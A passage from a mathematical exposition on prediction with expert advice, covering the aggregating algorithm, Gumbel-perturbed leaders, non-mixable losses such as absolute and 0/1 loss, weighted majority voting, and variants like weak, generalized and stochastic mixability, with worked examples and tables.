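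The converted rule loses the usual rule's main attraction, its speed. When the experts are all the paths through a road network, the usual rule makes a draw by adding noise to each road and computing one shortest path, however many paths there are. The substitution function needs the probability that each path is drawn, and Li and Tewari note that these probabilities generally have no closed form. A learner could estimate them from repeated draws, with some error.

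### Meeting the conditions without a useful bound

The lemma converts a rule's log-loss bound, but some rules that meet its conditions, such as follow the leader, have no finite bound to convert. Suppose expert A forecasts rain with certainty every day and expert B always gives it a 50% chance. It rains on the first day and stays dry on the second. After the first day, A has no loss and B has a loss of 0.69, so follow the leader copies A's forecast and suffers an infinite loss on the second day. Expert B's total loss over the two days is only 1.39, so no finite function of the best expert's loss can bound the log loss of follow the leader.

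Uniform noise can also lead to infinite loss. *Move from Perturbed scheme to exponential weighting average* (Xiao, 2015) calculates the chance of choosing each of two experts when the noise is uniform between 0 and $u$. An expert that trails by $\Delta$ has weight $(u-\Delta)^2/(2u^2)$ if $\Delta \le u$, and zero if $\Delta$ is larger. In the second case, the loss is infinite if the leader gives the outcome probability zero.

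Under squared error the imaginary experts' log losses never exceed 2, so infinite losses cannot arise, but the converted rule still does badly. When one expert has all the weight, the only prediction that satisfies the mixability inequality is that expert's own, so the learner copies the leader. Kalai and Vempala describe a sequence on which this fails. Two experts have losses of 0 and $\frac12$ in the first round, and after that the losses alternate between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the current leader always loses 1 in the next round. Over the 1,000 rounds after the first, the learner loses 1,000 and each expert loses 500.

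Follow the leader does much better when the leader can't move far. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider squared error with one constant expert for every point of the unit ball, in any number of dimensions. The leader is then the average of the past outcomes, and the outcome of round $t$ shifts that average by at most $2/t$. They show that the regret is at most $8(1 + \ln T)$. This bound comes from the arrangement of the experts and doesn't rely on log loss.

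### Gumbel noise gives the Bayesian weights

One noise distribution makes follow the perturbed leader identical to a rule with a good bound. A random number $Z$ has the Gumbel distribution with unit scale if

$$\Pr(Z \le z) = \exp(-e^{-z}),$$

which is the same as saying that $e^{-Z}$ has an exponential distribution with mean one.

**Proposition.** With independent Gumbel noise of unit scale, expert $e$ leads with probability

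$$\frac{e^{-L^e}}{\sum_j e^{-L^j}}.$$

*Proof.* The leader has the smallest $L^e - Z^e$, and therefore the smallest $e^{L^e} e^{-Z^e}$. Think of this last number as the time at which expert $e$'s alarm clock rings. It is an exponential waiting time with rate $e^{-L^e}$. When several such clocks run independently, the chance that a given one rings first is its rate divided by the sum of the rates. ∎

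Under log loss, these are exactly the weights of the Bayesian mixture with equal priors. The log-loss regret is therefore at most $\ln N$, and the lemma gives a regret bound of $(\ln N)/\eta$ for any $\eta$-mixable loss. For unequal priors, the learner adds $\ln w(e)$ to expert $e$'s noise.

The conversion multiplies the losses by $\eta$ before adding noise, which is equivalent to adding noise of scale $1/\eta$ to the original losses. For squared error with outcomes 0 and 1, the noise should have scale $\frac12$. A learner who adds unit noise to the unscaled losses is running the aggregating algorithm with $\eta = 1$, and its regret bound doubles from $\frac12 \ln N$ to $\ln N$.

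Abernethy and colleagues trace the equivalence to a private remark by Adam Kalai, which Manfred Warmuth wrote up as a short note in 2009. They add that researchers on probabilistic choice models seem to have known it earlier. It is now familiar enough that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) mentions it in a footnote. The equivalence applies to independent noise on each expert. Putting Gumbel noise on each road of a network, as Xiao also suggests, does not produce Bayesian weights on the paths, because a sum of Gumbel variables does not have a Gumbel distribution and paths that share a road share its noise.

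### Exponential noise

Kalai and Vempala's exponential noise looks like a close substitute. Xiao compares the two for a pair of experts. With noise of unit scale, an expert trailing by $\Delta$ gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{-\Delta}}{2} \;\text{ with exponential noise}, \qquad \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} \;\text{ with Gumbel noise}.$$

The two are equal in a tie. For large $\Delta$ the first is half the second, and that factor of two alone would hardly matter under log loss. But the Bayesian proof needs each round's denominator to cancel the previous round's numerator, and with exponential noise they don't cancel.

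In fact, no constant regret bound holds at this scale. Take two experts who alternate: in each round one gives the actual outcome probability 1 and the other gives it $q$, with $0 < q < 1$, and in the next round they swap. Starting from a tie, the mixture gives the first outcome probability $(1+q)/2$. The expert who erred now trails by $-\ln q$ and has weight $q/2$, so the mixture gives the second outcome probability

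$$\frac{q}{2} \times 1 + \Big(1 - \frac{q}{2}\Big) \times q = \frac{q(3-q)}{2}.$$

Each expert gave the pair of outcomes probability $q$. The mixture gave it

$$\frac{(1+q)(3-q)}{4}\, q = \Big(1 - \frac{(1-q)^2}{4}\Big)\, q,$$

which is smaller. The experts are then tied again and the cycle repeats, so the regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With $q = \frac12$, it reaches 32 after 1,000 rounds. Bayesian weights give the pair probability exactly $q$ and lose nothing.

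The problem arises when the experts are nearly tied, because the trailing expert's weight then falls twice as fast with exponential noise as with Gumbel noise. The rule shifts weight too quickly, much as the aggregating algorithm does when $\eta$ is too large.

The harm remains after conversion. The next table returns to squared error, with one expert who always predicts 0, another who always predicts 1, and outcomes that alternate between 1 and 0, starting with 1. The substitution function uses $\eta = 2$ throughout, and the noise scales apply to the original losses.

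| Noise | Weight of an expert trailing by 1 | Regret after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None (follow the leader) | 0 | +125.0 |
| Exponential, scale ½ | 0.068 | +25.6 |
| Gumbel, scale ½ | 0.119 | −29.5 |
| Exponential, scale 1 | 0.184 | −84.4 |

Doubling the exponential noise fixes the problem on this sequence, but that alone does not prove a constant bound. Kalai and Vempala's guarantee for much larger noise still holds.

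### Rules that look at outcomes that did not occur

Follow the leader has a well-known repair under log loss. When the experts are the members of a parametric family, such as all coins with a fixed bias, following the leader means forecasting with the maximum likelihood estimate, as Kotłowski, Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Following the Flattened Leader*, point out. After a single 1, the leading coin is the one that always lands 1, and a 0 in the next round costs an infinite loss. Kotlowski and Grünwald (2011), in *Maximum Likelihood vs. Sequential Normalized Maximum Likelihood in On-line Density Estimation*, fix this by including the outcome being predicted in the likelihood and rescaling the result:

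$$p_t(x) = \frac{\max_e P_e(x_{1:t-1})\, p_t^e(x)}{\sum_y \max_e P_e(x_{1:t-1})\, p_t^e(y)}.$$

After a single 1, this rule gives another 1 a probability of 0.8. For exponential families with $k$ parameters, its proven regret bound is $\frac{k}{2}\ln T$ plus a constant.

The rule is the last-step minimax algorithm. Takimoto and Warmuth (2000) derived it differently in *The Last-Step Minimax Algorithm*, by minimizing the worst-case regret in each round as if that round were the last. It has the good log-loss bound that follow the leader lacks, but it fails the lemma's conditions. The sum in the denominator runs over every outcome $y$, so the forecast depends on the probabilities the experts assigned to outcomes that did not occur. Koolen and van Erven give it as their example of an algorithm that does not qualify.

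Normalised geometric averaging, the earlier example of a rule that multiplies forecasts together, fails for a similar reason. With fixed weights $w(e)$, its forecast is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_e p^e(x)^{w(e)}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \prod_e p^e(y)^{w(e)}.$$

With three outcomes, both rules can produce forecasts that are not mixtures of the experts' forecasts. Suppose two experts with equal records and equal weights forecast (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Every mixture gives the third outcome probability 0.1, but last-step minimax gives it 0.059 and geometric averaging gives it 0.150.

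With two outcomes, both forecasts lie between the experts' forecasts, so the learner can always find weights that reproduce each one, but those weights change with the experts' current forecasts. The table again assumes equal records and, for geometric averaging, equal weights $w(e)$.

| Forecasts of A and B | Last-step minimax | Implied weight of A | Geometric average | Implied weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
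| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.710 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.529 | 0.471 | 0.600 | 0.571 |

The experts' past losses are the same in both rows, yet the weights differ, which the past-loss condition forbids.

The objection still applies when the experts are coins with fixed biases. Their forecasts never change, so the learner could write the last-step forecast as a mixture whose weights depend only on past outcomes. But the regret bound holds only for those coins, and the imaginary experts in the lemma's proof behave quite differently. The objection does not apply when a Bayesian mixture gives the same forecasts. *Horizon-Independent Optimal Prediction with Log-Loss in Exponential Families* (Bartlett, Grünwald and colleagues, 2013) shows that among one-parameter exponential families with Jeffreys' prior, this happens for essentially three: the Gaussian, the gamma and one member of the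 Tweedie family. For these, the learner can convert the Bayesian mixture, although a regret bound in terms of $\ln T$ needs a new argument for the new loss.

For geometric averaging, less is at stake. Its log loss is

$$-\ln p(x) = \sum_e w(e)\big(-\ln p^e(x)\big) + \ln Z,$$

and $Z$ is at most 1, so the loss never exceeds the weighted average of the experts' losses. The ordinary mixture has the same guarantee and qualifies for the lemma, so the learner can convert that rule instead. What has no counterpart is the bonus $-\ln Z$, which is 0.41 in the three-outcome example. It measures how much whole distributions disagree, and experts who predict single numbers supply no such distributions.

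### The universal portfolio

Thomas Cover's universal portfolio, which divides money among $N$ stocks every day, meets both conditions and has an excellent bound, but the bound means something different after conversion. *Universal Portfolios* (Cover, 1996) sets the target as the best constant rebalanced portfolio in hindsight. A constant rebalanced portfolio trades every day to restore fixed shares of wealth $b(1), \dots, b(N)$ in the stocks.

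Rebalancing between stocks can earn more than holding any one of them. Suppose one stock never moves and another doubles and halves on alternate days. Neither gains anything in the long run, but an even split, rebalanced daily, multiplies the money by 1.5 on one day and 0.75 on the next, a gain of 12.5% every two days.

The universal portfolio spreads its starting capital over all constant rebalanced portfolios and leaves each to grow. Kalnishkan (2009), in *The Aggregating Algorithm and Laissez-Faire Investment*, calls this laissez-faire. With a uniform prior over the portfolios, the final wealth is at least that of the best constant rebalanced portfolio divided by $(T+1)^{N-1}$. A Dirichlet prior with parameters $\frac12$, which favours lopsided portfolios, reduces the divisor to $2(T+1)^{(N-1)/2}$. In the example with two stocks, the logarithm of the best portfolio's wealth is 58.9 after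 1,000 days. The universal portfolio's log wealth is lower by at most 6.9 with the uniform prior and at most 4.1 with the Dirichlet prior.

The universal portfolio becomes a log-loss rule if, as in the earlier investment example, each stock is an expert and its daily price factor stands in for a probability. The share of money in each stock is a mixing weight. It depends only on past price changes, so the rule qualifies. The bound's comparison term is also a function of the experts' losses, so the lemma applies. For the uniform prior, it gives

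$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(a_t, x_t) \;\le\; \min_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(-\frac{1}{\eta}\ln \sum_e b(e)\, e^{-\eta\,\ell_t^e}\Big) + \frac{N-1}{\eta}\ln(T+1).$$

The term in large brackets is the mix loss of the fixed weights $b$. Under log loss with $\eta = 1$, it equals the loss of the averaged forecast $\sum_e b(e)\,p_t^e$, which is the quantity we want in the bound. Under squared error, it differs from the loss of the averaged prediction $\sum_e b(e)\,a_t^e$, sometimes by a large amount.

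Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the outcome is 0.3 in every round. A fixed average with weights 0.7 and 0.3 predicts 0.3 and has zero loss. For $\eta = 2$, however, its mix loss is 0.180 per round, because the mix loss depends only on the size of each expert's loss and not on the direction of its error. Putting all the weight on the first expert gives the smallest mix loss for any fixed weights, 0.09 per round. The converted universal portfolio therefore shifts its weight to that expert, its predictions approach 0, and its loss approaches 0.09 per round. It still satisfies its bound, even though its total loss keeps growing while that of the best fixed average stays at zero.

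A learner competing with fixed averages has to treat each average as an expert, with a loss computed from its prediction, as VT-MOS did for weather forecasts. In Cover's investment problem, it makes no difference whether the experts are stocks or rebalanced portfolios, because a portfolio's loss follows from the price changes of its stocks. Under squared error, an average's loss depends on the experts' predictions as well as their losses, and using the averages as experts instead of the original experts leads to a different algorithm with different guarantees.

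## Losses that are not mixable

The conversion needs a mixable loss as well as a suitable log-loss rule. Two of the most widely used losses, absolute loss $|a-x|$ and 0/1 loss, are not mixable. Under 0/1 loss, the learner must predict 0 or 1, and loses 1 if the prediction is wrong and nothing if it is right.

Both losses fail on the same pair of experts. One predicts 0, the other predicts 1, and each has weight $\frac12$. Whichever of the two outcomes occurs, one expert loses 1 and the other loses nothing, so the mix losses are

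$$m(0) = m(1) = \frac1\eta \ln\frac{2}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

**Proposition.** Neither absolute loss nor 0/1 loss is $\eta$-mixable for any $\eta > 0$.

*Proof.* The average of $1$ and $e^{-\eta}$ is larger than their geometric mean, $e^{-\eta/2}$, so both mix losses are below $\frac12$. Under absolute loss, a prediction $a$ between 0 and 1 loses $a$ if the outcome is 0 and $1-a$ if it is 1. These two numbers add up to 1, so at least one of them is $\frac12$ or more. Under 0/1 loss, each of the two possible predictions loses 1 on one of the outcomes. ∎

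For absolute loss, a smaller $\eta$ narrows the gap but does not close it. The loss of the best prediction, $\frac12$, exceeds the mix loss by 0.12 when $\eta = 1$ and by 0.0125 when $\eta = 0.1$. For 0/1 loss, the gap is more than $\frac12$ at every $\eta$.

### What no learner can guarantee

Suppose the outcomes are fair coin flips. Every prediction then has an expected absolute loss of $\frac12$, so the learner's expected total loss is $T/2$. Whichever of the two constant experts does better has an expected total loss about $0.4\sqrt T$ below $T/2$, because by luck it usually matches more than half of the flips. The learner's regret must therefore be at least that large on some sequence.

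With $N$ experts who predict by flipping coins independently, the luckiest does even better, and the lower bound rises to about $\sqrt{(T \ln N)/2}$ when $N$ and $T$ are large. These experts can predict 0 or 1, unlike those in the lower bound for squared error, because extreme predictions do not increase the average absolute loss. Haussler and colleagues credit Cesa-Bianchi and others with showing that the best possible regret under absolute loss is of order $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Haussler and colleagues themselves proved a lower bound of that order for any smooth two-outcome loss for which the denominator in their formula for $1/\eta$ is negative somewhere or zero throughout an interval.

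This means no algorithm can guarantee a regret bound of $C \ln N$ for any constant $C$. If a loss is not mixable, no learner can guarantee constant regret even against two experts. Kalnishkan and Vyugin (2007) restate this result of Vovk's for finitely many outcomes in *The Weak Aggregating Algorithm and Weak Mixability*.

Regret is worse under 0/1 loss. If an opponent always picks the outcome the learner did not predict, the learner's loss after $T$ rounds is $T$. One of the two constant experts is right at least half the time, so the regret is at least $T/2$.

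### A multiple of the best expert's loss

Vovk handles such losses by letting the learner's loss exceed the mix loss by a constant factor. Write $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, and let $c(\beta)$ be the smallest $c$ such that, for all expert predictions and weights, some single prediction loses at most $c$ times the mix loss whatever the outcome. He calls this function the mixability curve. It is never below 1, and it equals 1 exactly when the loss is $\eta$-mixable. If the best expert's total loss is $L$, the total mix loss is at most $L + (\ln N)/\eta$, so

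$$\text{learner's loss} \;\le\; c(\beta)\,L + a(\beta)\ln N, \qquad a(\beta) = \frac{c(\beta)}{\ln(1/\beta)}.$$

For 0/1 loss the curve has a simple formula. Let $p$ be the total weight of the experts who predict 1. The mix losses are

$$m(0) = \frac1\eta\ln\frac{1}{1-p+p\beta}, \qquad m(1) = \frac1\eta\ln\frac{1}{p+(1-p)\beta}.$$

A learner who predicts 1 loses only if the outcome is 0, which requires $c\,m(0) \ge 1$. A learner who predicts 0 needs $c\,m(1) \ge 1$. Since the learner can choose, $c$ only has to be 1 divided by the larger mix loss. The hardest case is $p = \frac12$, where both equal $\frac1\eta\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}$. Hence

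$$c(\beta) = \frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}, \qquad a(\beta) = \frac{1}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}.$$

When $\beta = 1/e$ (so $\eta = 1$), both are 2.63. The last three columns of the table give the upper bound on the number of mistakes with ten experts.

| $\eta$ | $c(\beta)$ | $a(\beta)$ | Best expert makes 0 mistakes | 20 mistakes | 200 mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.05 | 20.5 | 47.2 | 88.3 | 457 |
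| 0.5 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 10.5 | 56.2 | 467 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 2.63 | 6.1 | 58.7 | 533 |
| 2 | 3.53 | 1.77 | 4.1 | 74.7 | 710 |

A large $\eta$ works well when the pool has a nearly perfect expert, and a small one when every expert errs often. The factor falls towards 2 as $\eta$ shrinks, but it cannot go below 2 because the opponent can contradict every prediction. Kalnishkan and Vyugin describe Vovk's constants as optimal for his form of bound.

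### Weighted majority voting

The derivation also shows that the learner should predict 1 when $m(0) > m(1)$, which happens exactly when $p > \frac12$. The learner therefore makes whichever prediction has more total weight, and may break ties either way. Here the aggregating algorithm is the weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth.

Voting gives a direct proof of the bound. Whenever the learner errs, experts with at least half the weight have erred too, and their weights are multiplied by $\beta$. Each mistake thus multiplies the total weight by at most $(1+\beta)/2$. An expert with $L$ mistakes still has weight $\beta^L/N$ from its initial share, so if the learner has made $M$ mistakes,

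$$\frac{\beta^L}{N} \;\le\; \Big(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\Big)^{M}.$$

Solving for $M$ gives $c(\beta)L + a(\beta)\ln N$ again.

Vovk works through a small example with three experts and $\eta = 1$.

| Round | Weights | Experts' predictions | Learner | Outcome | Mix loss | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0 |
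| 3 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

The two best experts make one mistake each. The learner makes two, and the guarantee is at most 5.5. In both rounds where the learner errs, its loss is well above the mix loss but less than 2.63 times as large.

For absolute loss, the two experts at 0 and 1 are again the hardest case, and the curve of $c$ against $\eta$ is exactly half as high. The learner can now divide the loss between the two outcomes, so $c$ only has to satisfy $c\,(m(0)+m(1)) \ge 1$. This gives $c = 1.32$ at $\eta = 1$ and about $1 + \eta/4$ for small $\eta$. A learner who knows $L$ in advance can set $\eta = 2\sqrt{(\ln N)/L}$ and keep the regret close to $\sqrt{L\ln N}$.

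A learner that randomises can get this better bound for its expected 0/1 loss. If it predicts 1 with probability $a$, its chance of a mistake is $a$ when the outcome is 0 and $1-a$ when the outcome is 1, which equals the absolute loss of predicting $a$. This requires the opponent to choose the outcome without seeing the random draw.

### Regret that grows like √T

Kalnishkan and Vyugin instead keep the factor at 1 and let the additive term grow. They call a loss weakly mixable if a learner can keep its regret against any two experts below some function that grows more slowly than $T$. For finitely many outcomes, they prove that a loss is weakly mixable if and only if the finite part of its superprediction set is convex. Absolute loss meets this condition, because its set is everything on or above the line from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, but the 0/1 loss does not. For every loss that does not meet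 the condition, they construct two experts with fixed predictions such that any learner's regret grows in proportion to $T$ on some sequence.

With a convex set, the learner can always find a prediction that does at least as well as the plain weighted average of the experts' losses, whatever the outcome. For losses between 0 and 1, this average exceeds the mix loss by at most $\eta/8$, by a standard inequality of Hoeffding. Exponential weights therefore guarantee

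$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}, \qquad \text{which is } \sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} \text{ at } \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}}.$$

This matches the lower bound for absolute loss. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds it comes to 34, compared with 1.15 for squared error.

That choice of $\eta$ requires knowing $T$ in advance, but the weak aggregating algorithm works without it. In round $t$ it recomputes all the weights from the experts' total losses so far, using $\eta_t = \sqrt{\ln N}/(B\sqrt t)$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. Kalnishkan and Vyugin prove a regret bound of $2B\sqrt{T\ln N}$, about 2.8 times the bound for known $T$. Vovk and Zhdanov tried the algorithm on betting odds.

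When losses are unbounded, an expert with any positive weight can make the weighted average loss arbitrarily large, so a learner that only matches this average can fall arbitrarily far behind in a single round. Kalnishkan and Vyugin first replace each expert's prediction with one whose losses stay below a ceiling and are at most $\varepsilon$ higher than before. They then lower $\varepsilon$ in stages over the game. The resulting regret grows more slowly than $T$, but they give no general rate. Their theorem covers the loss $(1-a)^{-\alpha}-1$, $a^{-\alpha}-1$ from the earlier section on constants, for which Haussler and colleagues had no bound in either direction. This loss is not mixable, but its superprediction set is convex.

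### Changing the mixing rule

Perhaps exponential weights are the obstacle. Reid, Williamson and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Mixability via Entropic Duality*, replaced them with a whole family of rules. Each rule comes from a convex function $\Phi$ of the weights, which they call an entropy. Let $D_\Phi(\mu', \mu)$ be the height of $\Phi(\mu')$ above the tangent to $\Phi$ at $\mu$. For current weights $\mu$, the generalised mix loss is

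$$\min_{\mu'}\;\Big[\sum_e \mu'(e)\,\ell(a^e, x) + D_\Phi(\mu', \mu)\Big].$$

The minimising $\mu'$ balances moving weight to the experts who did well against staying close to $\mu$, and it becomes the next set of weights. If $\Phi$ is $1/\eta$ times the negative Shannon entropy $\sum_e \mu(e)\ln\mu(e)$, the minimum is the ordinary mix loss and $\mu'$ is the ordinary update.

A loss is $\Phi$-mixable if some prediction's loss never exceeds the generalised mix loss. The regret against expert $e$ is then at most $D_\Phi(\delta_e, \mu)$, where $\mu$ is the starting distribution and $\delta_e$ puts all the weight on $e$. Reid and colleagues attribute this bound to the fact that raising every expert's loss by the same amount raises the mix loss by that amount. This holds for every entropy and makes the sum over rounds telescope, as in the log-loss proof.

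Some of these bounds are much smaller than $\ln N$. When $\Phi$ is the sum of squared weights, the bound is below 1 for any number of experts, but no loss of interest is $\Phi$-mixable. Suppose expert A has all the weight. With this $\Phi$, the mix loss falls below A's loss whenever another expert does better than A, because shifting a little weight adds very little to $D_\Phi$. Mixability would then require the learner to match A on every outcome and beat it on some, which is impossible unless A's prediction was already poor. Shannon entropy avoids this because an expert with zero weight can never regain any. Reid and colleagues prove that $\Phi$-mixable losses exist only if $\Phi$ becomes infinitely steep as weights approach zero.

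Absolute loss is not mixable for any $\Phi$. Suppose the experts again predict 0 and 1, with weights $1-p$ and $p$. Their average loss is $p$ if the outcome is 0 and $1-p$ if it is 1. If $\Phi$ has a well-defined slope at these weights, moving a small enough weight $s$ to the better expert lowers the average loss by $s$ and adds a divergence of less than $s$. Both mix losses are therefore below the averages, so they add up to less than 1. Any prediction's two losses add up to exactly 1, so at least one of them exceeds the corresponding mix loss. A convex function has a well-defined slope at almost every point, so the argument works for some $p$.

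Mhammedi and Williamson proved the general result that every $\Phi$-mixable loss is $\eta$-mixable for some $\eta$. Using other entropies therefore does not make any more losses mixable, nor does it lower the worst-case bound.

### Changing what is scored

A learner may also be free to answer with a probability distribution over predictions. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*, study experts of this type, each of which maintains a distribution $q$ over the parameters $\theta$ of a model. They compare two ways to score it:

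$$\text{mean loss} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\ell(\theta)\big], \qquad \text{annealed loss} = -\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[e^{-\gamma\,\ell(\theta)}\big].$$

With $K$ experts, bounded losses and suitable tuning, the regret in mean loss is of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$. For the version that also tracks changes, this holds up to a logarithmic factor in $T$. The regret in annealed loss is at most $(\ln K)/\gamma$ for any loss function.

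The fast bound needs no mixability because the annealed loss is a mix loss. If the learner predicts with the weighted mixture of the experts' distributions, the exponential of $-\gamma$ times its annealed loss is the weighted average of the same quantity for the experts, just as under log loss. For absolute loss with $\gamma = 1$ and experts at 0 and 1, the even mixture has an annealed loss of 0.38 under both outcomes, equal to the mix loss. But a prediction drawn from that mixture has an expected absolute loss of 0.5. The annealed loss never exceeds the expected loss but can be lower, so a small regret in one does not guarantee a small regret in the other.

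Jun and Ohn therefore use the two scores for different goals. In one application, the learner sets thresholds for prediction intervals under pinball loss, which penalizes forecasts that are too high differently from those that are too low. The goal is a low expected pinball loss, so they use the mean loss and accept the slower rate. In another, the experts are regression models with different degrees of smoothness, scored by log loss. With $\gamma = 1$, the annealed loss is the log loss of the expert's overall forecast, which is the quantity of interest. They use about $\log_2 T$ experts, which is about 20 for a million rounds, and combining them adds at most $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

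The fast rate carries over to single predictions when the loss is $\gamma$-exp-concave, because the mean of the distribution then has a loss no higher than the annealed loss. Pinball and absolute loss are piecewise linear, so they are never exp-concave. Similarly, the CRPS guarantee applies to the learner's forecast distribution, not to the absolute error of a single number.

### Assuming random data

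The lower bound for absolute loss relies on outcomes that make all the experts equally good on average. If the data are random and one predictor is clearly better than the rest, the learner may do much better. Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2012), in *Mixability in Statistical Learning*, define a condition for this setting. Pairs of an input $X$ and an outcome $Y$ are independent draws from one distribution, and $F$ is a set of functions that predict $Y$ from $X$. The problem is $\eta$-stochastically mixable if some $f^*$ in $F$ satisfies

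$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\eta\,(\ell(f(X),Y) - \ell(f^*(X),Y))}\Big] \;\le\; 1 \qquad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F.$$

They proved that this condition holds exactly when the expected loss of $f^*$ is at most the expected mix loss for every weighting of the predictors in $F$. Mixability requires the inequality to hold for each outcome, but here it only has to hold on average.

The 0/1 loss can meet this condition. Suppose that for every input, $f^*$ is right with probability at least $q > \frac12$. Consider an input on which another classifier disagrees with $f^*$, so that exactly one of them is right. If $f^*$ is right with probability exactly $q$, the expectation is $q e^{-\eta} + (1-q)e^{\eta}$, which is at most 1 as long as

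$$\eta \;\le\; \ln\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

A higher probability lowers the expectation, and inputs where the two agree contribute 1. So the constant is the log-odds that $f^*$ is right, which is 2.2 for $q = 0.9$, 0.41 for $q = 0.6$, and 0 for $q = 0.5$.

For bounded losses, van Erven and colleagues show that stochastic mixability is equivalent to the best case of the margin condition, a standard assumption in classification. In that case the expected squared difference between the losses of $f$ and $f^*$ is at most some constant $B$ times the expected difference. *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning* (2016) contains a short proof of one direction, in a more general form. If $z$ is the difference between the two losses and $\eta$ is small enough, then

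$$\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta z}\big] \;\le\; \eta\,\mathbb{E}[z^2] - \mathbb{E}[z] \;\le\; (\eta B - 1)\,\mathbb{E}[z],$$

which is zero or less for $\eta \le 1/B$. With $q = 0.6$ and two classifiers that always disagree, $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 1$ and $\mathbb{E}[z] = 0.2$, so $B = 5$ and the proof allows $\eta = 0.2$, about half the true constant. For fair coins $\mathbb{E}[z] = 0$ and no $B$ works.

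Under this condition, a learner can use $n$ random examples to choose a predictor whose expected loss exceeds that of $f^*$ by an amount of order $(\ln|F|)/n$, where $|F|$ is the number of predictors. This rate is faster than the usual one, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates* (2014) establishes intermediate rates under a weaker version of the condition. *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) shows that many earlier conditions for fast rates are special cases of either stochastic mixability or the displayed inequality for $f^*$. It also shows that these two remain equivalent under weak assumptions in a more general setting.

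These results depend on the distribution. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions on the loss, the condition is equivalent to ordinary mixability if $F$ contains every possible predictor and the condition must hold for every distribution. Assuming random data therefore helps only by ruling out cases such as the fair coin, and the guarantee fails if the data stop behaving as assumed.

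### Adding up losses differently

Every bound so far concerns the sum of the losses over the rounds. Cabrera Pacheco, Derr and Williamson (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Loss Aggregation and an Adapted Aggregating Algorithm*, ask which other totals would be reasonable. They require a total that changes continuously, rises whenever any loss rises, does not depend on how consecutive losses are grouped, and is zero when all losses are zero. Such a total must have the form

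$$u^{-1}\Big(\sum_{t} u(\ell_t)\Big)$$

for some continuous, increasing function $u$ with $u(0) = 0$. The ordinary sum has $u(z) = z$, and $u(z) = z^2$ gives the square root of the sum of squares. A convex $u$ gives extra importance to large losses, so they interpret the choice of $u$ as the forecaster's attitude to risk.

The aggregating algorithm adapts easily. The learner applies it to the transformed loss $u(\ell)$, and the guarantee holds whenever that loss is $\eta$-mixable:

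$$\text{learner's total} \;\le\; u^{-1}\Big(u(\text{best expert's total}) + \frac{\ln N}{\eta}\Big).$$

Mixability therefore depends on both the loss and how it is totalled. If the total is the square root of the sum of squared losses, absolute loss becomes squared error, which is 2-mixable. If the best of ten experts then has a total of 10, the learner's total is at most $\sqrt{100 + \frac12\ln 10} \approx 10.06$. The learner is running the method for squared error, so this gives no new guarantee for the ordinary sum of absolute errors. For 0/1 loss, no choice of $u$ helps, because the transformed loss still has only two values.

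Log loss, however, is no longer mixable when we total losses by adding their squares. The transformed loss is $(\ln p(x))^2$, and for two outcomes the ratio in Haussler and colleagues' formula grows like $\ln(1/a)$ as the prediction $a$ approaches 0, so the constant $\eta$ is zero. Cabrera Pacheco and colleagues conclude that log loss is special in this theory because the total is found by adding the losses themselves. If we instead transform each loss by $u$ before adding, the loss $u^{-1}(-\ln p(x))$ takes its place, because applying $u$ to it gives log loss and the weights again follow Bayes' rule. For squares, that loss is $\sqrt{-\ln p(x)}$.

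## Whether one forecaster can serve many mixable losses at once

A weather service publishes one chance of rain, but the people who use it may score it with different losses. The reduction cannot serve them all, because it uses the loss $\ell$ and its $\eta$ both to set the weights and to turn those weights into a forecast.

Suppose experts A and B start with equal weights and the first outcome is 0. The learner runs the converted Bayesian mixture, once for log loss and once for squared error.

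| Round | Forecasts of A, B | Weight of A, log loss | Forecast, log loss | Weight of A, squared error | Forecast, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99, 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.691 |
| 2 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.214 | 0.188 | 0.337 |

In round 1 the two losses give the same weights, so the forecasts differ only because the substitution functions do. In round 2 most of the difference comes from the weights, because log loss penalises A's confident mistake far more heavily. Neither forecast can replace the other. In round 1, the log-loss forecast of 0.745 gives a squared error of 0.555 if the outcome is 0, above the mix loss of 0.492. The squared-loss forecast of 0.691 gives a log loss of 0.369 if the outcome is 1, above the mix loss of 0.294.

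The mixture's regret under squared loss can grow with time. Suppose expert A always forecasts with certainty, is wrong in the first round and is right in every later round, while expert B always forecasts 0.5. Under log loss, the first mistake reduces A's weight to zero, so the Bayesian mixture forecasts 0.5 from then on. The mixture's log-loss regret is at most $\ln 2$, because A's log loss is infinite and B is the best expert. But over 1,000 rounds the mixture's total squared error is about 250, and A's is 1.

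### An inequality for proper mixable losses

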